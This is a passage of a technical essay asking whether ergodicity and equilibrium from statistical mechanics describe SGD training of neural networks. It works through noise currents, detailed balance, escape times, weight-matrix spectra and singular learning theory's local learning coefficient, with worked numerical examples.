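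The bound gives almost no information about real models. GPT-3 has more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible full windows, and since their probabilities add up to 1, the smallest, ε, cannot exceed one in 10⁹⁶⁰⁰. The bound therefore becomes useful only after a comparable number of tokens. Zekri and colleagues set ε to one in a million to illustrate convergence, but no model with more than a million full windows can have an ε that large. Actual convergence may be much faster than the bound guarantees.

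Common settings also violate the conditions. Some sampling software discards improbable tokens, which gives them a probability of zero. At temperature zero, the text must eventually repeat itself, and different prompts may lead to different loops. Most replies end at a stop token. An agent's context also includes web pages and messages that the model didn't write.

Where the conditions hold, every text that fits in the window has a positive stationary probability, so an endless output would eventually contain every such text, including harmful ones. But a passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would appear only about once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Long-run frequencies also apply only once the prompt has stopped affecting the output. A chatbot is useful only well before that point, so these frequencies have little bearing on how it answers a question.

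*Knowledge as a Breaking of Ergodicity* (He and Lubchenko, 2024) argues that a generative model needs broken ergodicity to work properly. The paper's model consists of N spins, each up or down, with an energy for every arrangement, and it generates outputs by sampling arrangements from the Gibbs distribution. The training examples are a tiny minority of the 2ᴺ arrangements, so the others could take up most of the probability through sheer number. With 100 spins and a million equally likely learned patterns, keeping the total probability of the other arrangements below 1% requires their energy to exceed that of the learned patterns by at least 60 times the temperature. With 1,000 spins, the gap has to be about 680 times the temperature. Energy barriers then keep the model among its learned patterns, but they may also make patterns that were rare in the training data hard to reach.

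Their argument is mainly about how a spin model produces outputs, and they don't show that SGD must break ergodicity. But they find that if the model keeps only some of its interactions, the function that training minimises can have several separate minima. To deal with this, they suggest using one model for each minimum.

### One frozen network

If training were ergodic and continued forever, the average of any quantity over the run would equal its average over the stationary distribution of weights. But developers stop training and deploy the weights from a single moment. We could use the stationary distribution to describe the population of possible networks, but not to identify the one they deployed.

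The time-average argument is therefore even weaker for networks than for gases. A pressure gauge at least averages over many collisions, but a saved network is a single state. Some physicists treat every measurement this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Oliver Penrose's description of measurement as an instantaneous act, "like taking a snapshot". On this view, what has to be small is the fluctuation

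f(weights at the moment of saving) − average of f

Ergodicity doesn't determine how far a saved network's score can be from the run's average. An ergodic run could spend half its time on a rule that gets every test question right and half on one that gets them all wrong. Its average score would be 50%, but no saved network would score that.

The missing premise is self-averaging, which means that a quantity is nearly the same in almost every large member of the ensemble. Suppose the test error has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points over the stationary distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, there is at most a 1% chance that the error of a randomly chosen snapshot differs from 5% by more than one percentage point. This bound doesn't cover a snapshot that the developer chose for its low error.

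If a quantity is self-averaging, ergodicity helps little in predicting it. The Pythia runs with different seeds mostly reached similar accuracy, although no run passed through the others' weights. Ergodicity would help establish which distribution to average over, but we still could not use a prediction about the population to predict a network's individual answers, which vary much more than accuracy does.

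### How far one training run explores

No training run could be ergodic in the literal sense of visiting all the weights that fit the data. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged, and a layer of 1,000 units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings. A run of a million steps visits at most a million points. Missing the other orderings is harmless because they give the same function, just as it is harmless that a gas never goes through every exchange of its identical molecules. It would matter if the starting point restricted the functions that a run can reach.

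Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) answer this exactly for a very simple model in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. In its smallest version, the model's output is uwx, where x is the input and u and w are the weights. Only the product uw affects the output, so the weights (2, 1) and (4, ½) give the same function. Gradient descent with very small steps on all the data keeps u² − w² at its initial value. SGD instead shrinks this difference exponentially, at a rate proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, until u and w have equal size.

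Ziyin and colleagues describe this as a loss of ergodicity, because SGD doesn't visit all solutions of equal loss equally often. By the definition above, it is a departure from the Gibbs distribution, since SGD could still explore the balanced solutions ergodically. But they also find ergodicity broken in the strict sense. If u and w both start at zero, each weight's gradient contains the other as a factor, so neither ever moves. The stationary distribution is therefore not unique. When inputs and correct answers are positively correlated, it can be any mixture of the form

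(1 − z) × (weights stuck at zero) + z × (positive values of uw)

with z between 0 and 1, and the starting point determines which part a run belongs to.

Random initial weights are almost never exactly zero, so this trap rarely matters in practice when the noise is weak. But above a critical ratio of learning rate to batch size, every run in the model collapses to zero.

Larger versions add up several products of weights. With two weights in each product, the ratio between any two products settles at a constant that depends on the run, but this doesn't affect the output, which depends only on their sum. With three or more weights in each product, broken ergodicity does affect behaviour, because the distribution of the output depends on how many products are non-zero, and this number depends on the initial weights. However, these networks are linear, related to the diagonal linear networks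 that theorists often study, and the calculation replaces SGD's separate steps with continuous noisy motion.

For larger networks, the evidence comes from measurements. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for ageing, a property of glass. Glass moves more slowly the longer it has been cold. They saved a network's weights at time t_w, trained it for a further time t, and calculated the average squared change in a weight. This average depends only on t in a stationary process, but also on t_w in an ageing one.

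Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained image networks of up to about 300 million weights, mostly until long after the networks had fitted the training data. While the loss was falling, the networks aged, meaning that their weights changed more slowly the longer training went on. Once the loss approached zero, ageing stopped and the weights drifted almost at random, though the strength of the noise still changed. The paper attributes the slowing to a growing number of flat directions, along which the loss barely changes, and found no sign that the networks had to cross barriers. A network with only ten hidden units behaved much more like a glass, and its loss never reached zero.

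The late stage looks nearly stationary, but this doesn't establish ergodicity, because weights can drift steadily through one small region. Random drift takes four times as long to go twice as far. One of the networks, with 18 hidden layers and about 20 million weights, had not clearly reached the late stage when training ended. Large language models may never reach it, since they cannot fit trillions of tokens perfectly and their loss stays well above zero.

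Theory also provides evidence against a landscape of isolated valleys. Huang and Deng describe a proof that, in sufficiently large networks with ReLU-like units, all the weight settings with the lowest possible loss form one connected region. Experiments have also found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. A training run in such a landscape would not face the kind of barrier that stops a magnet from reversing. But SGD won't necessarily follow a path that connects two solutions, and the proof covers only networks that are very large relative to their training data. The fine-tuned copies of BERT that failed on swapped sentences lay in a different basin from the more successful copies, and ordinary training did not move them into the better one.

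## Whether training reaches equilibrium

A process can be stationary without being in equilibrium. The number of cars in each section of a busy roundabout may stay constant, so the distribution of traffic is stationary, but every car goes round in the same direction. In equilibrium, as many cars would cross between any two sections in one direction as in the other. The argument from statistical mechanics usually assumes that trained weights follow the Gibbs distribution, which describes systems in equilibrium. Whether SGD produces this distribution depends on the noise that random batches add to each training step.

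### From training steps to a differential equation

Suppose SGD draws each batch of B examples independently. The gradient on the batch equals the gradient on the full training set plus a random error. If C is the covariance matrix of the gradients on single examples, the error has covariance C/B, and one step is

new weights = old weights − η × (full gradient) − η × (random error)

Now count each step as η units of time, so that one unit contains 1/η steps. Over that unit, the full-gradient terms add up to about −∇L. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to (1/η) × η² × C/B = ηC/B. If the steps are small enough, they merge into a continuous motion:

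dθ = −∇L dt + √(2D) dW, with D = ηC/2B

Here θ is the list of all the weights and W is Brownian motion, the kind of random path that a pollen grain follows in water. The noise matrix D records how strong the noise is in each direction. If it is equally strong in all of them, C is a number c times the identity matrix, and D is the identity matrix times

T = ηc/2B

Theorists call T the effective temperature. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a batch size of B = 100 and c = 1, T is 0.0005. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves T unchanged. According to Huang and Deng, momentum, which carries over a fraction m of the previous step, multiplies T by 1/(1 − m), or by ten if m = 0.9.

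The equation is an approximation for small steps and independent, roughly normal errors. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, points out that shuffling the dataset once per pass breaks the independence, because each batch then depends on which examples SGD has already used. Very large batches are another exception, because they contain so little noise that the effects of finite step size become more important.

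Finite steps also matter where the loss curves sharply. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, the exact variance of the weight is the equation's value divided by 1 − ηh/2. The exact variance is about 5% larger than the equation's value when ηh = 0.1, twice as large when ηh = 1, and 20 times as large when ηh = 1.9. Training often drives the largest curvature towards 2/η, so the approximation is least reliable in a network's sharpest directions.

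### Equal noise and the Gibbs distribution

For a single weight, let p be the probability density of its value. The gradient carries probability downhill, while the noise spreads it from crowded regions to empty ones. Together they produce a current

J = −pL′ − Tp′

where the dashes mean derivatives with respect to the weight. Setting J to zero gives p′/p = −L′/T, and the solution is p ∝ exp(−L/T), the Gibbs distribution. With many weights the same calculation works if the noise has equal strength in every direction and doesn't depend on the weights.

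The Bayesian posterior is also a Gibbs distribution. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that researchers have used this connection to argue that SGD approximately samples the posterior.

### Two weights and three kinds of noise

A quadratic loss with two weights is enough to see what happens when the noise is unequal. Let

L = ½(w₁² + 4w₂²)

so that the curvature matrix H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The stationary distribution is normal and centred on the minimum, with some covariance matrix S. The gradient shrinks S at the rate HS + SH and the noise increases it at the rate 2D, so in the stationary state

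HS + SH = 2D

Each entry of S is therefore twice the matching entry of D, divided by the sum of the two curvatures involved. For example, the covariance of w₁ and w₂ is 2D₁₂/(1 + 4).

| Noise | D₁₁, D₂₂, D₁₂ | S₁₁, S₂₂, S₁₂ | Average loss | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0 | 1 | None |
| Aligned with the curvature (D = H) | 1, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2.5 | None |
| Correlated between the weights | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0.2 | 1 | Clockwise |

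Equal noise gives exactly the Gibbs distribution at T = 1, which has variances 1 and ¼.

Aligned noise also produces no current, but it doesn't weight points as the Gibbs distribution does. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have losses of 0.5 and 2, so the Gibbs distribution at T = 1 would make the first 4.5 times as probable as the second. Aligned noise makes them equally probable. No single temperature fits, because w₁ fluctuates as if T were 1 and w₂ as if T were 4.

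With correlated noise, the random pushes on the two weights tend to have the same sign, and a current remains. Dividing the current by the density gives the average velocity of the flow at each point:

J/p = (DS⁻¹ − H)w

At (1, 0) this velocity is (−0.29, −0.36), and at (0, 1) it is (1.43, 0.29). The flow follows ellipses clockwise around the minimum and completes a circuit in 9.6 units of time, or about 960 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, though individual paths are much more erratic.

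Detailed balance is the condition that a stationary process moves from any small region to any other as often as it moves back. Equal and aligned noise both satisfy it, so a film of the weights would look equally plausible played forwards or backwards. Correlated noise violates it, and playing the film backwards would show an anticlockwise flow instead of a clockwise one. Entropy production measures this difference as the average natural logarithm of the ratio between a path's probability and that of its reversal. In the example it is 0.6 per unit of time, so after ten units the logarithm averages 6, which corresponds to a path about 400 times as probable as its reversal.

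For a quadratic loss with normally distributed noise and one learning rate, Itin's condition for detailed balance is HD = DH, which means that the curvature (H) and the noise (D) have the same principal directions. Having the same temperature in every direction is a stronger requirement, as the example with aligned noise shows.

The average loss does not show whether there is a current. It is half the sum of the diagonal entries of D, so it equals 1 for both equal and correlated noise. A flat loss curve alone is therefore no evidence that the weights have reached equilibrium.

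### Noise and currents in real networks

SGD noise in neural networks varies greatly between directions. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, measured it in three image networks and found almost none in most directions. The rank of the noise matrix, the number of independent directions it covers, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. Huang and Deng report that the noise in many large networks is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, but warn that a common approximation behind this finding can be poor. Real noise may therefore resemble the aligned case in the example, in which weights spread further in the sharp direction than they would under a Gibbs distribution at T = 1. Such noise would also push training out of sharp valleys more readily than out of flat ones.

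Chaudhari and Soatto write the stationary distribution as exp(−Φ/T), where Φ is an effective potential that replaces the loss. Any positive density p can be written this way by setting Φ = −T log p, so the formula alone is not evidence of equilibrium. Under their assumptions, Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. In the two-weight example with aligned noise, Φ is ½(w₁² + w₂²), which has the same curvature along both weights, although the loss does not. An explicit formula for Φ exists only in special cases, such as the linear regression that Kunin and colleagues analysed.

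Chaudhari and Soatto looked for currents by training a small network on reduced images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data and discarding the first 1,000. The network's movements contained slow, repeating components, unlike the independent movements of ordinary Brownian motion, and its weights stayed correlated over long periods. They interpret this as motion around closed loops. Their proof of such loops assumes a unique stationary distribution and a current of a particular form. Slow drift along flat directions could also cause long correlations.

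Itin uses a more direct test, which compares the curvature of the loss along a step at the step's beginning and end. Reversing the order of the two states changes the sign of the difference, so the average difference must be zero if the process is reversible. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Itin found time-reversal asymmetry over limited periods of training. This rules out equilibrium during those periods, but part of the asymmetry could come from weights that had not yet become stationary.

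Gradient descent with finite steps is irreversible even when it uses all the data instead of random batches. On a quadratic loss with ηh = 0.1, one step forward followed by one step with the learning rate's sign flipped leaves the weight at 99% of its original value. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) add in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* that the exact reversal of an SGD step often has zero probability, because a finite dataset allows only a finite number of next positions. The ordinary entropy production is then infinite, so they add a little artificial noise to define a finite version.

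They also argue that treating the learning rate as a temperature is misleading. They trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with 5% of the correct tokens replaced at random. After 1,000 steps they raised the learning rate fivefold in one run and lowered it fivefold in another. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, the opposite of what heating does to a gas. A linear model behaved as expected.

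Ziyin and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that gradient descent with finite steps approximately follows

L + (η/4)|∇L|²

instead of the loss L alone. A higher learning rate increases the penalty on large gradients. A linear model has one minimum and can't escape the extra oscillation, but the transformer can move to a flatter region where its gradients vary less. The experiment is small, but the transformer's response is hard to reconcile with a simple temperature.

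*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports a similar negative result. None of the six SGD settings tested passed a fluctuation–dissipation test, which checks whether a system's random fluctuations and its response to a small push are related as they would be at equilibrium. Dong then injected extra noise to obtain a usable temperature.

### Rare jumps and escape from a valley

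The differential equation also assumes that errors are approximately normal. Some studies have found heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution would allow. They propose a Lévy process, in which the probability of an error larger than x falls roughly as x^(−α) for large x, with α below 2. If α is 1.5, doubling x makes errors above it only about 2.8 times as rare. Training could then leave a valley in a single jump, and the time before it does so would depend mainly on the valley's width and hardly on its depth.

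A Lévy process of this kind has infinite variance, so it has no noise matrix D and no effective temperature. The gradient error at fixed weights always has finite variance, because a finite dataset has finitely many possible batches. A Lévy process can therefore describe it only over a limited range. Huang and Deng describe the evidence for heavy tails as disputed. Heavy tails can also arise when the strength of the noise varies with the weights. In language models, one explanation is that a few words are very common and most are rare.

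The time training takes to escape a valley also depends on how the noise varies with the weights. The usual formula assumes that the noise is constant and equal in all directions. The average escape time then grows as exp(ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height of the barrier. If the loss is 0.1 at the bottom of the valley and 0.2 at the top of the barrier, and T is 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

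For squared error, however, the noise becomes stronger as the loss rises. Suppose that T is always a tenth of the current loss, so that it is still 0.01 at the bottom. A rough calculation then replaces ΔL/T with

10 × log(0.2/0.1)

which gives a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the valley ran from 0.001 to 0.101 instead, the barrier would have the same height but the factor would be about 10²⁰. Huang and Deng credit Mori and colleagues with the theoretical result that the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier, and on how many directions have unusually high curvature.

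In this model, the gradient noise disappears when a network reaches zero loss, so the network never leaves its valley. This is a simple way for ergodicity to break. Adding fresh random errors to the training labels at every step restores the noise, because the gradients on individual batches no longer vanish.

### The case that training comes close

A weaker claim is that SGD finds each function about as often as the Gibbs distribution would, even if it distributes the weights differently. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard et al., 2021) compared how often SGD and Bayesian sampling find the same function, and reported that the frequencies roughly agree. Many different weights compute the same function, so a current among them wouldn't affect this comparison. If the frequencies agree, a researcher could use the posterior to estimate which function a new run will probably find.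 The small transformers that learned one of two grammatical rules depending on the seed are a reason not to expect such agreement on every task.

*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a closer analogy with physics. In a scale-invariant network, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, give the weights before them this property.

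The loss then depends on the direction of the weight list but not on its length r. The gradient is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem each noisy step makes the list longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. The two effects balance when

r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/2λ

where d is the number of weights, σ² the strength of the noise and λ the weight decay. If λ plays the role of pressure and r²/2 that of volume, this becomes the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2. Under equal noise, the stationary distribution also has the Gibbs form.

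Sadrtdinov and colleagues first checked the theory in a simulation with three weights and equal noise, which closely matched its predictions. They then trained a narrow ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. It had 43,692 weights, and each run lasted a million steps. The length r followed the formula except at high learning rates and weight decay, but they had to use the measured noise strength, which varied between settings. The theory also predicts that raising log η and lowering log λ by the same amount increases the entropy of the stationary distribution, a measure of how widely the weights spread, by (d − 1)/2 times that amount. The measurements agreed within about 3%.

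Neither of these successes requires equilibrium. The formula for r needs only a stationary balance between lengthening and shortening. Itin explains the entropy result by an exact symmetry of SGD. Multiplying the learning rate by 4, dividing the weight decay by 4 and doubling the initial weights, while using the same batches, keeps the weights exactly twice as long as in the original run and pointing in the same directions. Doubling every length raises the entropy by (d − 1) log 2, or about 30,300 for this network, whatever the shape of the distribution and whether or not it contains currents.

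Two further tests could have been more informative because they involve the energy as well as the length and entropy. Sadrtdinov and colleagues could not apply them directly to ResNet-18 because unequal noise replaces the loss with the unknown potential Φ. The ideal-gas theory makes good predictions about real networks, but the tests it has passed do not establish that the networks follow a Gibbs distribution.

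Mathematicians have proved convergence to a Gibbs state for a different algorithm, noisy gradient descent. It uses the full gradient and adds normal noise of equal strength in every direction. In the limit of infinite width, the theory, called mean-field Langevin dynamics, follows the distribution of the neurons' weights. Each neuron moves in a potential that depends on all the others, so the final Gibbs distribution must satisfy a self-consistent equation like the one for a magnet. Huang and Deng give the rate of convergence as

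F(t) − F* ≤ exp(−2αTt) × (F(0) − F*)

where F is the free energy (the loss minus T times the entropy), F* is its lowest value and T is the strength of the added noise. The proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the distribution of neurons. It also needs a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition which ensures that the noise spreads probability quickly enough, and the constant α measures how quickly. With α and T both equal to 0.01, the bound falls by a factor of e every 5,000 units of time, or every 500,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

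For a network with N neurons, the remaining error per neuron is of order 1/N. This result is strong when the required noise is added, but it does not cover ordinary SGD, whose noise comes from the data.

### Which predictions need equilibrium

Theorists can still predict much about a process that never reaches equilibrium. In the example with correlated noise, the predicted covariance and average loss were exact despite the current. The table separates predictions that rely on the Gibbs distribution from those that require weaker assumptions.

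| Prediction | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Relative probability of two sets of weights, from their losses alone | Gibbs distribution with a known temperature |
| Which of two solutions training prefers, from their Bayesian free energies | SGD finds solutions about as often as the posterior would |
| Time to leave a valley, from exp(ΔL/T) | Constant noise, equal in all directions |
| Average loss and spread of the weights near a minimum | Known stationary distribution, with or without currents |
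| Effect of learning rate and weight decay on the length of scale-invariant weights | Stationary state and a measured noise strength |
| Average test error after a given number of steps | Known distribution at that time, which need not be stationary |

Even a stationary distribution may be too much to expect of a large model. Suppose that training starts from known weights on a quadratic loss. In a direction with curvature h and noise strength D, the variance after time t is

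(D/h) × (1 − exp(−2ht))

and it approaches its stationary value over about 1/(2ηh) steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, this takes 50 steps if the curvature is 1 but 500,000 if it is 0.0001. A trained network's loss is almost flat in most directions, so many of them may still be spreading when training ends. Developers also rarely keep the learning rate fixed, which changes the stationary distribution before the weights can reach it.

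Dynamical mean-field theory does not assume equilibrium, because it follows the distribution of weights through time, though so far only for simplified networks and data. If it can supply the distribution of trained weights, the argument from statistical mechanics does not require equilibrium either. However, the training loss and a temperature are not enough to determine that distribution without equilibrium. The theorist also has to know the noise, the starting point and the length of training.

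## Quantities measured from the weights of one trained network

Several methods compute a number from a trained network's weights, or from the loss at nearby weights, and use it to predict how well the network performs or how it responds to damage. Because the network is already trained, these methods don't need a distribution over training runs, although each makes its own assumptions.

### The spectrum of a weight matrix

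Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has N rows and M columns. Its spectrum is the list of eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. Each eigenvalue shows how strongly the layer amplifies signals along one direction in its input. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix lie below (1 + √(M/N))², which is 4 for a square matrix. Training introduces correlations between the weights, and some eigenvalues then grow far above this value.

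The theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation holds that in well-trained layers the largest eigenvalues follow a power law. Above some starting value x₀, the density of eigenvalues of size x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 2, one in ten of the eigenvalues in this tail is more than ten times x₀. If α is 4, only one in a thousand is. With k eigenvalues in the tail, the standard estimate of the exponent is

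α = 1 + k / (sum of log(x/x₀) over the tail)

For a tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with x₀ = 1, this gives 1.96. Starting the tail at x₀ = 2 leaves 2, 4 and 8, and gives 2.44. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, but the choice of x₀ still matters. The usual procedure tries every start and keeps the one whose fitted curve has the smallest maximum distance from the measured cumulative distribution. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) shows a layer of the image network VGG19 for which two different starts fit almost equally well, and says such cases are not uncommon.

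According to the theory, α = 2 marks a layer that has learned as much as possible from the data without overfitting. A value below 2 suggests that the layer may have overfitted. Martin and Hinrichs report that α lies between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of layers in large, well-trained networks. In 2021 Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney applied these measures to hundreds of published models without using any training or test data. They found that power-law measures were better than measures based on the size of the weights at ranking models within an architecture family and at distinguishing well-trained models from poorly trained ones.

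SETOL tries to derive these rules from statistical mechanics. It models each layer as a linear student that learns to imitate a teacher, uses an annealed average to get a formula for the layer's contribution to accuracy, and inserts the measured eigenvalues into that formula. The derivation also gives a new condition for ideal learning, which is that the eigenvalues in the tail, suitably scaled, should multiply to 1. Martin and Hinrichs find that this condition and α = 2 tend to hold at the same time in a small three-layer network and in large published models. But both are calculated from the same eigenvalues, so their agreement is weak evidence that either predicts accuracy.

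Most of the support for this method comes from its developers. Martin and Hinrichs mention another group that found no power law in networks' weight matrices, and suggest that the group did not estimate α and x₀ together. The four-number example shows why this could matter, but the freedom to choose x₀ also makes a power law easier to find. The theory's categories come from random matrices whose entries are independent and have heavy-tailed distributions. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that the entries of real weight matrices look nothing like this, and that nobody knows what spectrum a trained layer should have in the limit of large size.

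Even a perfect ranking of models by accuracy would not predict their answers. The one-unit networks with weights (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same spectrum, with eigenvalues 25 and 0, but give different outputs on (1, −1). Rotating a layer's inputs leaves its spectrum unchanged but can change what the network computes.

### Accuracy predictors trained on other networks

Researchers can train a second model to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, instead of deriving a formula. They train many networks, measure each one's accuracy, and fit the model using summary statistics such as the mean and variance of each layer's weights. Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues did this in 2020 with a large collection of small image networks. They reported that simple statistics were enough to rank the networks accurately, and that the models could also rank networks trained on other datasets.

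A predictor of this kind learns which weights tend to accompany high accuracy under certain training recipes, and the association may not hold under a different recipe. For example, the weight statistics that van der Wal and colleagues used for the Pythia models accounted for differences in accuracy only at the model size where two training runs had gone wrong. Weight statistics may therefore be better at detecting failed training than at distinguishing between good networks.

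Some changes to the weights do not affect behaviour. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights into a hidden layer and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output the same. The variance of the weights into the layer quadruples, and so do the eigenvalues. The exponent α does not change, but a related measure that Martin and Hinrichs use, α × log₁₀(largest eigenvalue), rises by 1.8 for a layer with α = 3. Scaling each hidden unit by a different factor can also change α. Networks from one recipe rarely differ in this way, but somebody could easily use such rescaling to mislead a predictor.

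### The volume of nearby solutions

Singular learning theory uses a quantity that, in principle, such rescaling does not affect. Starting from a set of weights at a minimum of the loss, consider all the nearby weights whose loss is higher by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region, roughly as

volume ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, keeps the same value under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the minimum (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026).

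If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ is free, and the region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Each independent squared term adds ½. A w⁴ term is flatter near zero and adds ¼. A network with d weights therefore has λ = d/2 if its loss curves upwards in every direction, and a smaller λ if some directions are flat. In the two-weight network trained to output 5 on (1, 1), all solutions with positive output on that input lie on the line w₁ + w₂ = 5, and each has λ = ½.

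This is the λ that measures complexity in the earlier formula for the Bayesian posterior. Reversing the signs in that formula and dropping the constant gives the approximate free energy of the region around a solution,

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the loss at the minimum. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 20, while solution B has a loss of 0.012 and λ = 5.

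| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 284 | 166 | B |
| 85,000 | 1,077 | 1,077 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,276 | 12,069 | A |

The crossover from the simpler solution to the more accurate one is at about 85,000 examples.

The formula leaves out smaller terms. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the next one as −(m − 1) log log n, where m is a whole number that depends on the geometry, followed by a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. At 85,000 examples log log n is 2.4, so the extra term hardly matters here. The remainder could matter more, because it may be large for a network with many weights. If it favoured B by 10, the crossover would move to about 91,000 examples, and if by 1,000, to about 600,000.

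### Sampling near the trained weights

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for simple models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) provides an algorithm for polynomial models with two weights and suggests using its results to check approximate methods. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) bounds λ from above for a larger class of models. For language models, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

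The method starts from the trained weights w* and takes many noisy gradient steps around them. A pull towards w*, like that of a spring, stops the weights from wandering away. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, describe the distribution that the steps should sample as

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where β is an inverse temperature and γ is the strength of the spring. The estimate is then

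λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

A loss with one weight shows why this works. If L = ½hw² and there is no spring, the average loss under this distribution is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½, whatever the curvature h. A flat direction doesn't change the loss, so it contributes 0. A loss of w⁴ gives ¼. In each case the estimate equals the exponent in the volume formula.

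The spring introduces an error. With it, the quadratic direction contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

If nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.45 to the estimate of λ, but one with curvature 0.01 contributes only 0.05. Reducing γ to 1 raises the second figure to 0.45. A network has many directions of low curvature, so the estimate can depend heavily on γ. λ is never negative, but its estimate can be if training stopped before reaching a minimum and the sampler finds weights with a lower loss.

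This sampling uses a Gibbs distribution, but the researcher creates it by adding noise around an existing network, so it doesn't matter whether SGD reached equilibrium, explored all the solutions or drew the network from the posterior. The sampler only has to reach equilibrium in a small region, and the spring helps by pulling it back even along perfectly flat directions. λ̂ therefore measures one particular network, whether or not that network is typical.

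A local measurement at one solution doesn't show how often training reaches it. Predicting that frequency from free energies again requires assuming that SGD behaves like Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Compression and stages of training

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether λ̂ predicts how well a language model tolerates rounding of its weights. A solution with little room around it needs precise weights. For a small permitted increase in loss ε, their argument gives

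bits needed per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights. With ε = 1/1,024, a network with λ = d/2 would need 5 bits per weight, while one with λ = d/20 would need half a bit on average.

Researchers used Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, saved at various points in training. For each saved model, they rounded every weight to a fixed number of evenly spaced values, then found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Models with a higher λ̂ needed more values. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to linear, with a straight line accounting for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). Rounding doesn't involve sampling, so this is an independent check that λ̂ measures something real about large models.

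The straight lines leave out some of the saved models. Both λ̂ and the number of values needed rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will be strongly correlated. The formula assumes that ε is close to zero, but an increase of 0.5 in the loss cuts the typical probability of the correct token by 39%. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that λ̂ is sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differs from the true λ, which nobody knows for models of this size.

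Changes in λ̂ can also reveal stages of training. In a 2024 interview with Filan (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*), the mathematician Murfet described experiments in which language models with about three million weights passed through four or five stages with different kinds of learning. Most of these stages were hard to see in the loss curve alone. A refined version of λ̂ varies only the weights of one component, or measures the loss on only one type of text. Researchers have used it to follow how attention heads take on different roles during training. *Patterning* (2026) connects a model's internal structure to particular data using a related measurement called a susceptibility, which is how much an average over the nearby weights responds to a small change in the data.

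These measurements can therefore help predict how much rounding a model tolerates and when its internal structure is changing, but they do not determine its outputs. For example, the networks with weights (2, 3) and (6, −1) have the same loss and the same λ of ½, but give different outputs for the input (1, −1).

### Whether large networks are in the right regime

Vaintrob accepts λ̂ as a useful measurement but disputes the usual explanation of it. The free-energy formula describes what happens when the number of examples grows without limit while the number of weights stays fixed. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that large networks may need a number of examples exponential in the number of weights before the formula is guaranteed to hold. With realistic amounts of data, the terms it omits could be larger than λ log n.

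He also objects that exact flatness is fragile. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w². The exact λ is ½, because the squared term dominates very close to zero. But with 10,000 examples and β = 1, the sampling formula gives about ¼, because the squared term has little effect at that scale. The estimate approaches ½ only with something like 100 million examples. It correctly describes the volume of good solutions at each amount of data, but for most of that range it differs from the exact λ.

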